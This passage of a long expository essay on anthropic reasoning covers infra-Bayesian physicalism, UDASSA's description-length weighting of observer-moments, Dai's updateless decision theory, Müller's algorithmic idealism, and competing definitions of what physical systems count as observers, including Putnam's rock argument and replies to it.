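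The approach also keeps some of the information that a bridge rule used to carry. Part of it is now in the agent's code, which the agent doesn't have to learn. Programs can have access to their own code, but people don't know the program that their brains run, if there is one. More of the information is in the assumed connections between computations and physical events. When Filan asked how much work it takes to specify these, Kosoy answered that the agent starts with a prior over many possible connections and narrows them down with evidence. That is a better starting point than a separate rule for each camera, but the agent still has to learn how the physical world is linked to computations.

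### Acknowledged costs

The most controversial feature of the original theory was the monotonicity principle, under which an agent can never prefer that the world run fewer programs. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is then the worst possible outcome, and an extra copy of the agent can never make things worse. Kosoy and Appel call this odd because people can easily imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing.

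The principle comes from a limit on what the agent can know. However detailed a physical description is, a finer one might reveal more computations, perhaps in some structure smaller than any known field. The original bridge transform therefore never rules out that a program is running, so a world hypothesis can imply that an observation occurs but can never definitely exclude it.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the requirement with a more conservative bridge transform, which keeps only the possibilities in which the world runs no more computations than necessary. Hypotheses can now specify that a program is not running, and agents can prefer that it not run. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change in 2021 and worried that it would interfere with learning. The 2025 paper acknowledges a drawback of this kind. If the agent starts with no idea how computations and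 physical events are related, the new transform yields a confident belief that they are unrelated. Making the hypothesis more specific can then add possibilities that the vaguer hypothesis had excluded, although extra information should only rule possibilities out.

Another drawback is a commitment to computationalism, the view that what matters about a thing is the computation it carries out. Such an agent cannot care whether a world runs on quantum mechanics and simulates a classical world or the other way round, as long as both run the same programs. Kosoy finds this liberating in some ways and accepts that others may find it objectionable. The theory also lacks results about learning. Kosoy told Filan in 2022 that she and Appel had not yet proved any limits on how much an agent loses while it discovers which world it is in, and the 2025 paper still describes the missing connection to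 learning theory as the biggest gap.

Kosoy and Appel also question whether there is an objective fact about which programs a world runs. Their method counts the result of a computation as physically present if a hypothesis already asserts it, so which programs the world runs seems to depend on what the agent believes. They suggest that once an agent has learned the hypothesis, the result is physically present in the agent's own state, and that other agents could agree about this. They have not turned this suggestion into a theorem, and they would also need to answer the philosophical argument that any physical object runs any program under a suitable description.

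## Weighing an observer's location by the length of its description

One answer to the argument that any physical object runs any program is to give an interpretation less weight the longer its description is. A table that translated each state of a stone into the corresponding state of a person's brain would have to contain all of that person's experiences, whereas a rule for reading those experiences from the person's neurons could be much shorter.

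In the late 1990s the computer engineer Wei Dai applied this idea to the question of which observer one is, on a mailing list about theories in which every possible universe exists. The programmer Hal Finney developed it there. The approach is called UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". According to *UDASSA*, a wiki page on its history, the computer scientist Paul Christiano seems to have reinvented it in 2011.

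### The universal prior

The universal distribution, or universal prior, starts from a computer that can run any program. Its programs are strings of 0s and 1s that mark their own ends, so no program is the beginning of a longer one. Suppose we choose the bits by tossing a coin. A particular program of 10 bits then comes up with probability 1/1,024, and every extra bit halves the probability. The prior of a string x is the probability that the computer prints x:

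m(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p that print x

A string of a million zeros has a fairly high prior, because a program needs only about 20 bits for the number and a short instruction to print zeros. A record of a million coin tosses usually has no program much shorter than the record itself.

AIXI uses this prior to predict a stream of input, while UDASSA uses it to weigh single moments of experience. Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* divides conscious life into observer-moments, each too brief for any noticeable change. An observer-moment written as a string has a weight under the universal prior, and according to the theory, we should expect to find ourselves in moments with high weights. Christiano's post *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* contrasts this with the usual procedure, which uses simplicity to choose a universe and then needs a separate rule for the observers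 in it.

Finney suspected that most of the weight of an experience like ours comes from programs like the one for AIXI's camera, which generate a universe and then locate the observer in it. Locating the observer can take only a few hundred bits. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10⁸⁰ cubic metres and a brain has a volume of about a thousandth of a cubic metre, so about 280 bits are enough to pick out a brain-sized region. About 60 more pick out a particular tenth of a second since the Big Bang. The program also needs a bridge rule to translate the matter there into an experience, but listing the brain's contents directly would probably take billions of bits.

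A reader of Christiano's post objected that this should lead to solipsism. A universe and a pointer to an observer together determine the observer's mental state, so the mental state alone cannot be more complex than the pair. Christiano replied that the shortest way to print the mental state may be to generate the universe and look inside it, just as the shortest way to print a million digits of π is to calculate them. That answers the objection as stated, but nobody has shown that the shortest program has this form. It might compress the mental state in some other way, or simulate something much smaller than our universe. The same reader wondered whether the mind of Socrates, or of a cow, contains enough detail that the shortest program to print it would include all of modern physics.

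### Counting programs in two worlds

Suppose two worlds each contain 2²⁰ (about a million) sites, and each site has room for one observer. World A takes 100 bits to describe, and one of its sites contains an observer with my data. World B takes 105 bits, and 2¹⁰ of its sites contain such an observer. Naming a site takes 20 bits in either world. I leave out the bridge rule, which adds the same number of bits to both.

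World A has one program that prints my data. It is 120 bits long, so its weight is 2⁻¹²⁰. World B has 1,024 such programs, each 125 bits long, so their total weight is 2¹⁰ × 2⁻¹²⁵, or 2⁻¹¹⁵. The odds are therefore 32 to 1 in favour of B. The 5 extra bits of description reduce each program's weight by a factor of 32, but B has 1,024 times as many matching observers.

World C has the same laws as B but is about a million times as large.

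| World | Bits for the world | Sites | Observers with my data | Bits to name a site | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2²⁰ | 1 | 20 | 2⁻¹²⁰ |
| B | 105 | 2²⁰ | 2¹⁰ | 20 | 2⁻¹¹⁵ |
| C | 105 | 2⁴⁰ | 2³⁰ | 40 | 2⁻¹¹⁵ |

The extra observers in C make no difference, because each of them takes 20 more bits to locate. In general, if a world takes n bits to describe and d of its S sites contain an observer with my data, its weight is 2⁻ⁿ × d/S. The Self-Sampling and Self-Indication Assumptions together (SSA with SIA) would favour C over B by about a million to one. UDASSA divides by the number of sites, including the empty ones, so the weight depends on the density of observers with my data.

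For Katja Grace's two planets, this weighting gives the answer that looked best, a probability of 1/2 that both have life. It also draws the same distinction as Neal in the Presumptuous Philosopher problem, where a denser population of observers counts in a theory's favour but a larger universe doesn't.

*Problems with the Universal Distribution* (Finney, 2005) describes d/S as the fraction of a universe's resources used by the observer-moment. A brain that fills eight sites has eight pointers to it, so large brains get more weight than small ones, and slow brains more than fast ones. Finney concluded that we should be surprised to find that we are miniature or sped-up minds, unless there were enough of them to make up for their lower weight.

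This weighting is useful when it is unclear how many copies exist. Imagine a simulated person on a computer two atoms thick, which then splits down the middle into two computers one atom thick. Christiano predicts that the number of copies doubles but each becomes harder to specify, so the total weight stays the same and nobody has to decide when one copy became two. The drawback is that removing one layer, without making a second computer, would halve the person's weight although she could not notice any change. The effect of thickness depends on using pointers that name regions of space. A program that found the computer once and then followed it as a single object would hardly be affected by its thickness.

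### Programs that search for a type of observer

A pointer could also work by searching. The program defines a type of thing, such as a human brain, lists every example in the world and prints the experience of the one with a given number. The pointer's length then depends on how many examples there are, not on how many sites are empty.

Suppose that world A contains 4 observers of my type, one of whom has my data, and world B contains 4,096, of whom 1,024 have my data. The share with my data is a quarter in both worlds, so a search gives B no advantage. If defining the type takes t bits, the search programs have a total weight of 2^−(102 + t) in A and 2^−(107 + t) in B. We can add these to the weights of the programs that name a site.

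| Bits to define the type | Odds, counting both kinds of program |
|---|---|
| 5 | 28 to 1 for A |
| 13 | even |
| 30 | 32 to 1 for B |

A search behaves like SSA with the type as the reference class. The universal prior includes searches for every type that a program can define and gives the simplest types the most influence, so the dispute about reference classes becomes a question about which definitions are short. UDASSA's supporters count the absence of a reference class among its attractions, and they are right in the sense that nobody has to choose one by hand.

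Some of Finney's predictions depend on the answer. He argued that there should not be vastly more aliens than humans, or vastly more people in the whole future than are alive today. These conclusions, which resemble the Doomsday Argument, follow if programs find me by searching through all observers. If programs name sites instead, neither conclusion follows, because an alien adds no more to the program's length than an empty patch of ground does.

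Sleeping Beauty raises the same problem. *UDASSA* notes that if all three possible awakenings have equally long descriptions, the probability of heads is 1/3. But perhaps one bit specifies how the coin landed, and a second bit, for the day, is needed only after tails. The heads awakening then has a weight of 1/2 and the two tails awakenings 1/4 each, so the probability of heads is 1/2. The page's writer could not decide which description is correct under the theory.

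### Infinitely many rooms

The main attraction of UDASSA is that it can handle infinite worlds. Suppose a world contains infinitely many copies of me, in rooms numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. One simple code gives room 1 a label of one bit, rooms 2 and 3 labels of three bits, rooms 4 to 7 labels of five bits, and so on. The weights add up to

1/2 + 2/8 + 4/32 + 8/128 + … = 1

The copies therefore have a finite total weight, which we can compare with the weight of another world. The measurement of 2.7 kelvin also counts as evidence again in an infinite universe, which it did not under Full Non-indexical Conditioning. On the 3.1 kelvin theory, if one in a billion of my near-duplicates misreads the temperature as 2.7, and these are no easier to point to than the others, then pointers to them have on average a billionth of the near-duplicates' total weight. Brains that form by chance in empty space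 also have very little weight if they are sparse enough, even if there are infinitely many.

The same code gives room 1 half of the total weight and room 10 only 1/128, although the people inside are exactly alike. A room number doesn't seem like a reason to think you are more likely to be one of them than another. Suppose there are just two people, in rooms 1 and 2, and both use these weights. Each is 80% confident of being in room 1, so each accepts a bet that wins 1 dollar in room 1 and loses 3 dollars in room 2. Together they lose 2 dollars every time they bet.

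In a finite world this defect has a limit. If there are a million rooms, another program can give every room a label of about 20 bits, which stops any room's weight from falling too far below an equal share. An infinite world has no such limit, but it also can't be divided equally, because equal weights would add up to either zero or infinity rather than to one. Ordinary probabilities over infinitely many copies therefore have to favour some of them.

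It is still odd that the choice of programming language should affect which locations get more weight. Readers of Christiano's post asked whether living near an easily described landmark, such as a supermassive black hole, would make someone more likely to exist. The theory does imply such effects, though defining "supermassive black hole" may take too many bits for it to be a useful landmark. *UDASSA* notes that even a walk in the park could change the length of a person's coordinates without making her feel any more or less real.

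### Random events and the choice of computer

Finney thought that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics fitted UDASSA badly, because locating an observer would mean specifying which branch she is on, and that takes an enormous number of bits. He considered whether most of our weight comes instead from universes with a single history. If that history is random, the program is no shorter, because it has to list how each random event turned out. Finney concluded that a short program would have to generate the events with a pseudorandom number generator, a short program whose output merely looks random, and that everything in our lives would then have been settled before the Big Bang.

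This conclusion seems too strong. A pseudorandom universe has a great advantage only if some short generator reproduces the events we have seen. If none does, every program consistent with our observations has to list those events, whether it describes one history or many branches, so the added length cancels when we compare them.

The choice of computer is harder to deal with. A program for one universal computer can run on another if we add an interpreter to translate between them, so description lengths on the two computers differ by at most a constant, however long the string. Theorists usually ignore constants, but a 40-bit interpreter can change the odds between two worlds by a factor of about a trillion. In the example of A and B, a difference of five bits was enough to cancel the result. Finney worried that one computer might make heads more likely on the next toss and another might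 make tails more likely. He hoped that someone would eventually find a uniquely natural computer, but admitted that this sounded unlikely.

For ordinary prediction, more data reduce the problem, since even a bad choice of computer leads to only a limited number of mistakes. But data can't correct the relative weights of two locations where observers see the same things, and UDASSA was supposed to provide those weights. The prior is also uncomputable. We can approximate it by running more and more programs, but we never know how close we are, because a shorter program that is still running might yet print the string. Anyone applying UDASSA therefore has to guess which pointers are short, and can easily guess the ones that give the answer they already wanted.

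### Dai's ten-sided die

Dai later gave up the theory. *UDT2 and against UD+ASSA* reprints the first of two posts from September 2007 that explain why. In that post, a mad scientist has uploaded your brain to a computer you cannot escape. He throws a fair ten-sided die, numbered 0 to 9, and asks you whether it landed on 0. If you are right, he will support your family. If the die landed on 0, he makes 90 more copies of you before you answer. All the copies run identically, so they give the same answer.

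Of the 100 copies in the ten possible outcomes, 91 are in the outcome where the die shows 0, so under the self-selection assumption you are 91% confident of 0 just before you answer. Dai would still answer "no", because the number of copies doesn't affect anything he cares about. His family gets the money in nine outcomes out of ten if he answers "no", and in only one if he doesn't.

The case doesn't prove that 91% is the wrong credence. If the die shows 0, 91 copies jointly earn a single payment, so each can count itself as responsible for 1/91 of it. "Yes" is then worth 0.91 × 1/91, or 0.01 of a payment, and "no" is worth 0.09. A halfer could accept Beauty's bets by similar reasoning. One reader of the reprinted post also doubted the 91% figure, since a program needs extra bits to specify one copy. If copying divides an observer's weight instead of multiplying it, the credence goes back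 to 10%. Dai's stronger point is that he reached the right decision without using either credence.

Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, objected to the prior itself, both because no computer is privileged and because computation is only a small part of mathematics. The prior gives no weight to a world containing, for example, a device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop, which no computer can do. We should allow for such worlds unless we are certain that they can't exist. Dai tried basing the weights on the length of a description in set theory, which covers much more of mathematics, but then he had to choose a set theory, and some conceivable devices still fell outside it. He also warned that an AI built on the universal prior would never come to believe in anything uncomputable, whatever evidence it saw.

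He concluded that no objective weights were needed. If we don't treat ourselves as a random sample of observers, we don't need a distribution to sample from. The weights can instead express how much we care about what happens in each possible world, and people can reasonably differ about that.

### Choosing a policy in advance

Dai adopted updateless decision theory instead. An agent compares policies, which are plans for responding to every possible observation, and adopts the one with the best results across all the worlds in a prior that it never updates. For the die, it only needs to compare "always answer yes" with "always answer no".

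*UDT2 and against UD+ASSA* describes a case where choosing a whole policy works better than choosing each action separately. Someone copies you and gives the copies the numbers 1 and 2. Each copy has to choose A or B without communicating, and each gets 10 dollars if they choose differently. If an agent chooses the best action separately for each number, neither copy has a reason to prefer A to B. An agent that chooses a policy can adopt "A if I am number 1, B if I am number 2", which ensures that the copies choose differently.

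*Another attempt to explain UDT* illustrates the central idea with Sleeping Beauty, who can act as if there were no fact about whether it is Monday or Tuesday. She chooses for both awakenings at once. She needs to settle what each policy would bring about and how much she values the result, but not whether the probability of heads is 1/2 or 1/3.

The earlier disagreements then become disagreements about value. Suppose I choose a policy for what to do if I read 2.7 kelvin, in a universe large enough to contain every observation. If I care about all the observers my policy affects, in proportion to how common they are, I should act as if the temperature is 2.7. The policy helps nearly everyone if that is true and misleads only a few if it isn't. If I care only that someone gets it right, the reading makes no difference to what I should do. The prior also still needs finite weights in infinite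 worlds. If the weights are degrees of care, I no longer have to claim that a person in room 1 is more likely to be me than a person in room 10, but it is hard to defend caring 64 times as much about the person in room 1.

### Algorithmic idealism

UDASSA gives each observer-moment a weight but doesn't connect one moment to the next. If someone copies me today and copies the copy tomorrow, the theory assigns weights to the three resulting people but doesn't settle whether I should expect to be the original with probability 1/2 or 1/3.

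In *Algorithmic idealism*, the physicist Markus Müller (2025) bases a theory on the question of what an observer will experience next. He imagines a dying patient who has paid a company to scan his brain and run it in a simulated world. The patient asks whether he will really wake up there. His doctor answers that a human exists now, that a computer will run a simulation later, and that there is nothing else to know. Asking the simulated person would not settle the question, because he will report having woken up in any case. Müller thinks it absurd that nothing should follow about what the patient ought to expect.

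Müller's theory drops the assumption that an observer is part of a world. Its first postulate is that at any moment I am a "self state", an abstract pattern that fixes everything there is to say about me, including my past and future. The second is that the chance of some other state coming next is the chance that a universal method of induction would assign to it, given my present state. Müller treats this chance as a law of nature, whereas it would ordinarily be an estimate of what some unknown world is about to do.

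In the bit model, a simple version of the theory, a self state is a finite string of 0s and 1s, and each step adds one bit. The chance that the next bit is 1 is the chance that a universal computer with random input prints a 1 next, given that it has printed the string so far. After a long run of n 1s, the chance of a 0 is usually on the order of 1/n. Müller avoids choosing a computer by counting only results that hold for every universal computer as predictions of the theory. This is better than Finney's hope for a natural computer, but it leaves the theory with fewer definite numbers.

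Existential evidence is useless here because every self state exists as a mathematical object, so "someone observed this" is true of every possible observation. There is also no fact about which of several copies I am. If my present state occurs in an ordinary brain on Earth and in countless brains that formed by chance, I am the pattern they share. What I should expect depends only on that pattern, which contains a long record of life on a planet. By induction, I should expect that life to continue, however many of the chance brains are about to dissolve.

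### Getting the external world back

The theory has to explain why we nevertheless seem to live in a world with simple laws. Müller relies on two theorems about the bit model. If a computable process generates a string, predictions by universal induction converge on the process's probabilities. So if physics is computable in the right sense, the theory's predictions match those of physics wherever there is a long record.

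The other theorem starts from the self states. Suppose that bits actually arrive with the probabilities given by universal induction. Then, for any computable process whose shortest program has k bits, there is a chance of at least 2⁻ᵏ that these probabilities converge on those of the process. From then on, an observer can predict her experiences by pretending that she lives in a world that runs the process. The guaranteed chance is highest for simple worlds, but it is small even for them, at only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for a world of 100 bits. The theorem therefore explains why simple worlds have an advantage over complicated ones better than it explains why one should expect any particular world.

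Müller's theory recovers other people in a similar way. Suppose that Alice sees Bob's brain in her world. The physics of her world gives probabilities for what the brain will do next, and induction from the pattern in the brain gives probabilities for what Bob will experience next. If the pattern contains enough information about Alice's world, the two sets of probabilities agree, and Alice and Bob share a reality. If not, they can differ. Müller imagines watching a simulated woman called Charlie and then placing a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit beside her house. The Charlie on the screen is astonished, but the rabbit was not part of her self state, and induction from that state predicts an ordinary day. From her own point of view, she most probably never meets the rabbit. Müller calls the Charlie on the screen a "probabilistic changeling". For the same reason, switching off a simulation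 that has run without interference does not end the lives of the people in it.

Müller's main support for giving up a fully shared world comes from quantum theory. A thought experiment published in 2020 involves four observers, two of whom measure laboratories containing the other two. If quantum predictions hold there, no single set of joint probabilities can cover what all four observe, unless we give up a weak principle of locality or the assumption that the experimenters' choices are independent of what they measure. This is a reason to doubt that everyone's observations always fit into one list of facts, but it falls far short of showing that nobody is part of a world at all.

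No outside observer could check whether Charlie met the rabbit. *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), an updated version of Müller's *Foundations of Physics* article from the same year, answers that success with public predictions would be evidence for the private ones. But Müller's theory makes the same public predictions as ordinary physics. Someone who combines ordinary physics with SSA or SIA makes different private predictions, so experiments can't favour Müller's theory over theirs. The theory's best claim to an advantage is that it derives simple laws from something more basic instead of assuming them.

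Two technical problems remain. In the bit model, each state contains all the earlier ones, so observers can't forget anything. Müller is working on a version that allows forgetting. The theory also has yet to reproduce the distinctive statistics of quantum experiments, which Müller regards as an important test. Müller tentatively advises the patient to be hopeful, though the patient may not have needed to pay the company, since the simulated world exists mathematically whether or not anyone runs it.

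The theory doesn't require a self state to belong to an observer. Müller's example is the planet Earth, described in cubes a billionth of a metre wide. Its fossils and libraries are the record used to predict by induction what happens next.

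## What makes a physical system an observer or agent

Müller's theory can treat a planet as a self state whether or not the planet observes anything. Most other approaches need a narrower idea of an observer. "There exists an observer who observed this" is true in a world only if something there has the observation, so we need to know what kinds of things can have observations.

Five cases show how the proposed definitions of an observer or agent differ. The first is a book that lists everything I have observed. The second is a recording of my brain, played back by a machine that reads the brain's states from a tape and goes through them in the same order. The other three are a thermostat, a lookup table that behaves as I do because it stores my response to every possible series of inputs, and a running simulation of my brain and its surroundings.

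### Carrying the right data

Hartle and Hertog treat an observer as a physical system with certain data, D. In their simplified model every observer is a copy of us, so a book that records D would not be an observer. But their formula uses only the probability that D occurs in a region of space. If D is just information, the book contains as much of it as an observer's brain does, so the formula would not distinguish them.

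The difference affects one of their applications. The cosmological constant determines how fast the expansion of the universe accelerates, and its observed value is tiny. Physicists including Steven Weinberg argued that if it were much larger, space would have expanded too quickly for galaxies to form. Hartle and Hertog get this result from their formula without a further principle, because a history without galaxies almost certainly lacks D. This reasoning holds if D requires living scientists. But if a page with the right symbols is enough, a large enough universe without galaxies could also contain D, because particles would occasionally form such a page by chance.

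*The Physics of 'Now'* (Hartle, 2008) presents a more demanding model, the information gathering and utilising system (IGUS), which collects information about its surroundings and uses it to direct its behaviour. Hartle's example is a robot with a row of memory registers. At regular intervals it erases the oldest image, moves the others along by one and stores a new image in the first register. One computation maintains a simplified model of the robot's surroundings, which might include the locations of food and predators. A second combines this model with the newest image to predict what will happen and decide what to do.

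Hartle calls these processes "unconscious" and "conscious", but he says a mechanical description could replace both words, and he leaves open whether the robot is conscious. The newest image is the robot's present because of how the robot uses it. A stack of photographs with the same images has no present, since nothing updates them or acts on them. The book therefore fails the test, although Hartle counts a history book as part of the model of the world that humans share as one collective IGUS. The recording also fails. It plays back the robot's images and decisions in the right order, but the tape determines each decision, and the images don't affect the decisions.

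### Sensing, changing state and acting

Elshatlawy, Rickles and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers*, look for the simplest system that could count as an observer. Their minimal observer has internal states, inputs and outputs. One rule determines the next state from the present state and the input, and another determines the output from the state. A boundary separates the system from its surroundings, and its outputs must change the surroundings in ways that affect its later inputs.

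A thermostat meets these conditions. It switches to ON when it senses cold and to OFF when it senses heat. The ON state turns on the heater, which warms the room and changes the next reading. An electron does not qualify, because it has no internal mechanism that updates its state in response to a measured input. Elshatlawy and colleagues do not claim that a minimal observer is conscious.

This definition and Hartle's both describe agents, since they require action as well as observation. Requiring action seems too strict for questions about evidence. Suppose a completely paralysed woman sees that an instrument reads 2.7 kelvin. Nothing she does affects what she will see next, so she is not a minimal observer, yet she has learned as much about the background radiation as the astronomer beside her.

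The definition is very permissive in another respect. It includes the thermostat, which stores only its latest reading. A lookup table with a camera and motors would also qualify, although nobody could build one that reproduced a person's behavior. Even with only ten bits of input per second, the table would need about 2⁶⁰⁰, or 4 × 10¹⁸⁰, entries to cover every possible minute of input, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

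### Whether a rock runs every program

Some theories, such as infra-Bayesian physicalism, define an observer by the computation it carries out. This definition could count a simulation as an observer but not a closed book. But in 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object carries out every computation of a certain kind, which would make the definition useless.

His argument uses finite-state automata, machines with a list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Take an automaton that alternates between states A and B, and a rock that sits on the ground from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation from outside keeps disturbing the rock, so it is never in the same total physical state twice. s₁ stands for all the physical states it passes through in the first minute, s₂ for those in the second, and so on.

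| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the rock | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| State of the automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

Putnam defines one physical state as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and another as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆". The rock alternates between them, so it runs the automaton. With different labels, the same rock runs any other automaton of this kind during the same seven minutes. Searle reached a similar conclusion in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), and his best-known example is a wall that runs the WordStar word processor.

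If running the right automaton were enough to have my observations, every world with a rock in it would contain someone who observed what I did. The existential evidence that someone made these observations would then be certain under almost every hypothesis, even in a small universe.

Chalmers (1996) replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that Putnam matches only the states that happen to occur. To run an automaton, an object must also be one that would have gone into the right next state from any of the automaton's other states. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) makes the same point about multiplication. An object that multiplies must give the right answer for other numbers too, so being able to read "3 × 3 = 9" into it once is not enough. Putnam's rock fails this requirement because a slightly different disturbance might have sent it into a state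 with no label, and because, if the automaton has a state C that does not come up in those seven minutes, nothing about the rock corresponds to it.

Chalmers then found that the rock's defenders could repair both faults. Suppose the object contains a clock, which reliably goes through a fixed sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and the unused dial settings correspond to the automaton's unused states. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore runs every automaton that has no inputs. Chalmers concluded that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, because each starting state leads to only one sequence, whereas a person would have reacted differently if different things had happened.

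Even when we include inputs, a simple machine can count as running a more complex computation. Suppose one machine prints 0 whatever number it receives, and another checks whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way. If the first machine also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, we can match its states to those of the second, including the states that would have followed other inputs. The first machine then counts as testing for primes. By the same reasoning, a lookup table that reproduces my behaviour might count as running my mind.

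Chalmers therefore required the parts to match as well as the whole. In a combinatorial-state automaton, each state is a list of components, and the rules specify how each component depends on the others. An object runs the automaton only if each component corresponds to a separate region and the regions affect one another as the rules specify. An object that wasn't really running the automaton could meet this condition only if every region kept a record of the earlier states of all the others. With three regions, the records would triple at every step, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large. A brain has far more than three parts, so no real rock or lookup table could meet the condition this way. Chalmers admits that an impossibly large object still could, and he leaves open what further condition would exclude it.

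The rule for matching states is still a weak point. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a result by Sutter and colleagues that, if any rule is allowed, every artificial neural network implements every algorithm under minimal conditions, even on a causal account of implementation. The rule therefore needs some restriction. Chalmers's requirement of separate regions is one, and UDASSA's penalty for long descriptions is another.

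By contrast, *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) treats computation as a description that an observer imposes on a system, and concludes that consciousness must depend on what the system is in itself. If computation is such a description, it can't define an observer, because we would already need an observer to determine what the system computes. Chalmers accepts that a system usually runs several computations and that we choose which to describe, but holds that whether it runs a particular one doesn't depend on us. This seems right if there are limits on how we may match physical states to computational states.

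### A replayed recording

Chalmers's requirement excludes a replayed brain, because the tape would continue in the same way whatever happened to the rest of the machine. But an observation is an actual event, and it is not obvious why it should depend on what would have happened otherwise.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised this difficulty in 1989 with an example of two machines, which *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016) describes. Klara performs a computation that supposedly makes it conscious. Olympia goes through the same states by replaying a recording of Klara, and seems too simple to be conscious. Maudlin then attaches a copy of Klara to each step of the recording, ready to take over if anything departs from it. Nothing does, so the copies stay idle. But Olympia would now respond correctly if something did change, and therefore runs the computation. If running the computation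 is enough for consciousness, adding the idle copies has made Olympia conscious.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, uses the same weakness to revive part of Putnam's argument. He argues that, over a limited period, every open physical system goes through a sequence of states that matches a given program running on a given input. He concludes that no account of what a system computes can explain feelings or visual experiences. Colin Klein replies to Maudlin that Olympia relies on the stored results of a computation done elsewhere, so it is not the kind of machine computationalists had in mind.

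Klein's point matters for evidence even if it doesn't settle whether Olympia is conscious. A recording of my brain normally exists only where my brain existed first, so whether the recording counts as an observer doesn't affect whether a world contains someone with my observations. Whether it counts does matter if recordings can form by chance, or if we count how many observers have those observations.

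The four definitions so far give these verdicts:

| Case | Carries my data | Hartle's IGUS | Minimal observer | Runs my brain's computation (Chalmers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book of my observations | Yes | No | No | No |
| Replayed recording | Yes | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | No | Yes | No |
| Lookup table with sensors and motors | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Running simulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its parts interact as the brain's do |

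The condition in the last cell matters because calling something a brain simulation doesn't establish how its parts work. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) likewise judges a simulation by the causal organisation of the machine that runs it.

### Conscious beings

We could instead say that an observer is any conscious being. This fits the way people talk about observing, but it leaves most of the five cases in dispute. Elshatlawy and colleagues note that even a thermostat might have a very rudimentary form of consciousness under integrated information theory, which measures consciousness by how far a system integrates information.

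Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, doubts that there is a fact about which physical systems are observers. On this view, consciousness is a label that our brains apply to some physical processes, with no sharp boundary in nature. Tomasik asks whether an observer could be a program that prints one of its own variables, a particle detector, two mirrors facing each other or an arrow pointing at itself. Limiting observers to beings who can reason about their own existence doesn't help much, because we would still have to decide whether someone counts while she is thinking about her plans for the evening.

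A term with a vague boundary can still have clear cases. "Heap" is vague, but a pile of a million grains is clearly a heap. The vagueness becomes a problem when the answer to a question about cosmology depends on how many borderline cases there are.

### Stoica's argument against structure

All the definitions in the table describe an observer by its structure, meaning its parts, their relations and how they change. In *Sentient observers and the ontology of spacetime*, Stoica (2024) argues that no structural definition can be enough.

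In quantum mechanics, a vector in an abstract space represents the state of the world, and mathematical operators on that space represent quantities such as position. A unitary transformation, which resembles a rotation, turns these operators into another set with the same relations to one another. Some of these transformations also leave unchanged the law for how the state changes over time. Stoica concludes that this structure alone cannot determine which operators represent position.

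As an analogy, suppose a lamp is on and Alice remembers that it is on. We can redescribe the world using "lamp*", which is on whenever the lamp is off. Alice's memory has the same structure in the new description, but lamp* is off, so her memory is wrong. We would normally dismiss lamp* as a silly description. Stoica claims that in quantum mechanics there are redescriptions that preserve all the relations and laws, and that nothing in the structure therefore makes our description the right one.

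The argument then has four steps:

1. If an observer is only a structure, anything with the same structure in any of these descriptions is an observer too.
2. For any fact Alice remembers, there are descriptions in which a structure exactly like her has the same memory while the fact is different. These descriptions are spread evenly over the possible values.
3. A random structure of this kind would therefore know nothing about its surroundings. With ten independent yes-or-no facts, it would have only a 1/1,024 chance of being right about all of them.
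4. We do know many facts about our surroundings. So some of these structures are not observers.

The argument depends mainly on its fourth step, in which Stoica assumes that we know facts about the outside world. From this he infers that observers have something besides structure, which he identifies with sentience. Alice cannot confirm the fourth step by consulting her memories, because every structure with those memories would be just as sure of it. Most people will still accept it. But it contradicts the third step only if we should regard ourselves as random members of the whole collection, with every redescription counting equally.

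Someone who thinks observers are structures can reject that assumption. Bostrom addressed a similar problem with freak observers in a large universe by changing how observations count as evidence, without adding anything to physics. Giving shorter descriptions more weight might also help, since most of the alternatives would presumably take far longer to specify than ours. Adding sentience does not explain much by itself, because nothing about sentience implies that the sentient structures are the ones with accurate memories.

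Stoica's argument does cause a problem for Chalmers. The redescriptions preserve the laws, so the matching structures would also have behaved correctly in situations that did not occur. Chalmers could exclude many of these structures by requiring their parts to occupy separate regions of space. But if Stoica is right, the structure of the world doesn't determine what counts as space, so this requirement needs another justification.

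### Burock's charge of hidden dualism

Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, thinks the search for a definition of "observer" reveals a mistake in the sampling rules. In Leslie's emerald example, someone with an emerald should bet on belonging to the larger group. Burock replaces the people with green balls, three in one group and five thousand in the other. If I am holding one of the balls and don't know how I got it, I should likewise assign a probability of 5,000/5,003 to its having come from the larger group, so the reasoning doesn't depend on people being observers.

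According to Burock, the real difficulty is assigning probabilities when nobody has specified how a selection was made. Statisticians have studied such problems without mentioning observers. Suppose the gaps between buses are equally often 8 and 16 minutes. Someone who arrives at a random moment is twice as likely to arrive during a long gap, so the average wait is 6 minutes and 40 seconds instead of 6 minutes. Data from a computer program that samples the gaps at random moments need the same correction.

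Burock argues that if observers are physical systems that scientists can identify and count, they have no special status, and one could reason equally well from the sizes of ant colonies. The class of observers would also include car navigation systems. If observers are something more than physical systems, he argues, physics has no terms for them, and "the probability that I observe this, given the theory" is undefined. He calls sampling arguments implicitly dualist because they rely on observers being more than physical to make them seem important, and on observers being physical to count them.

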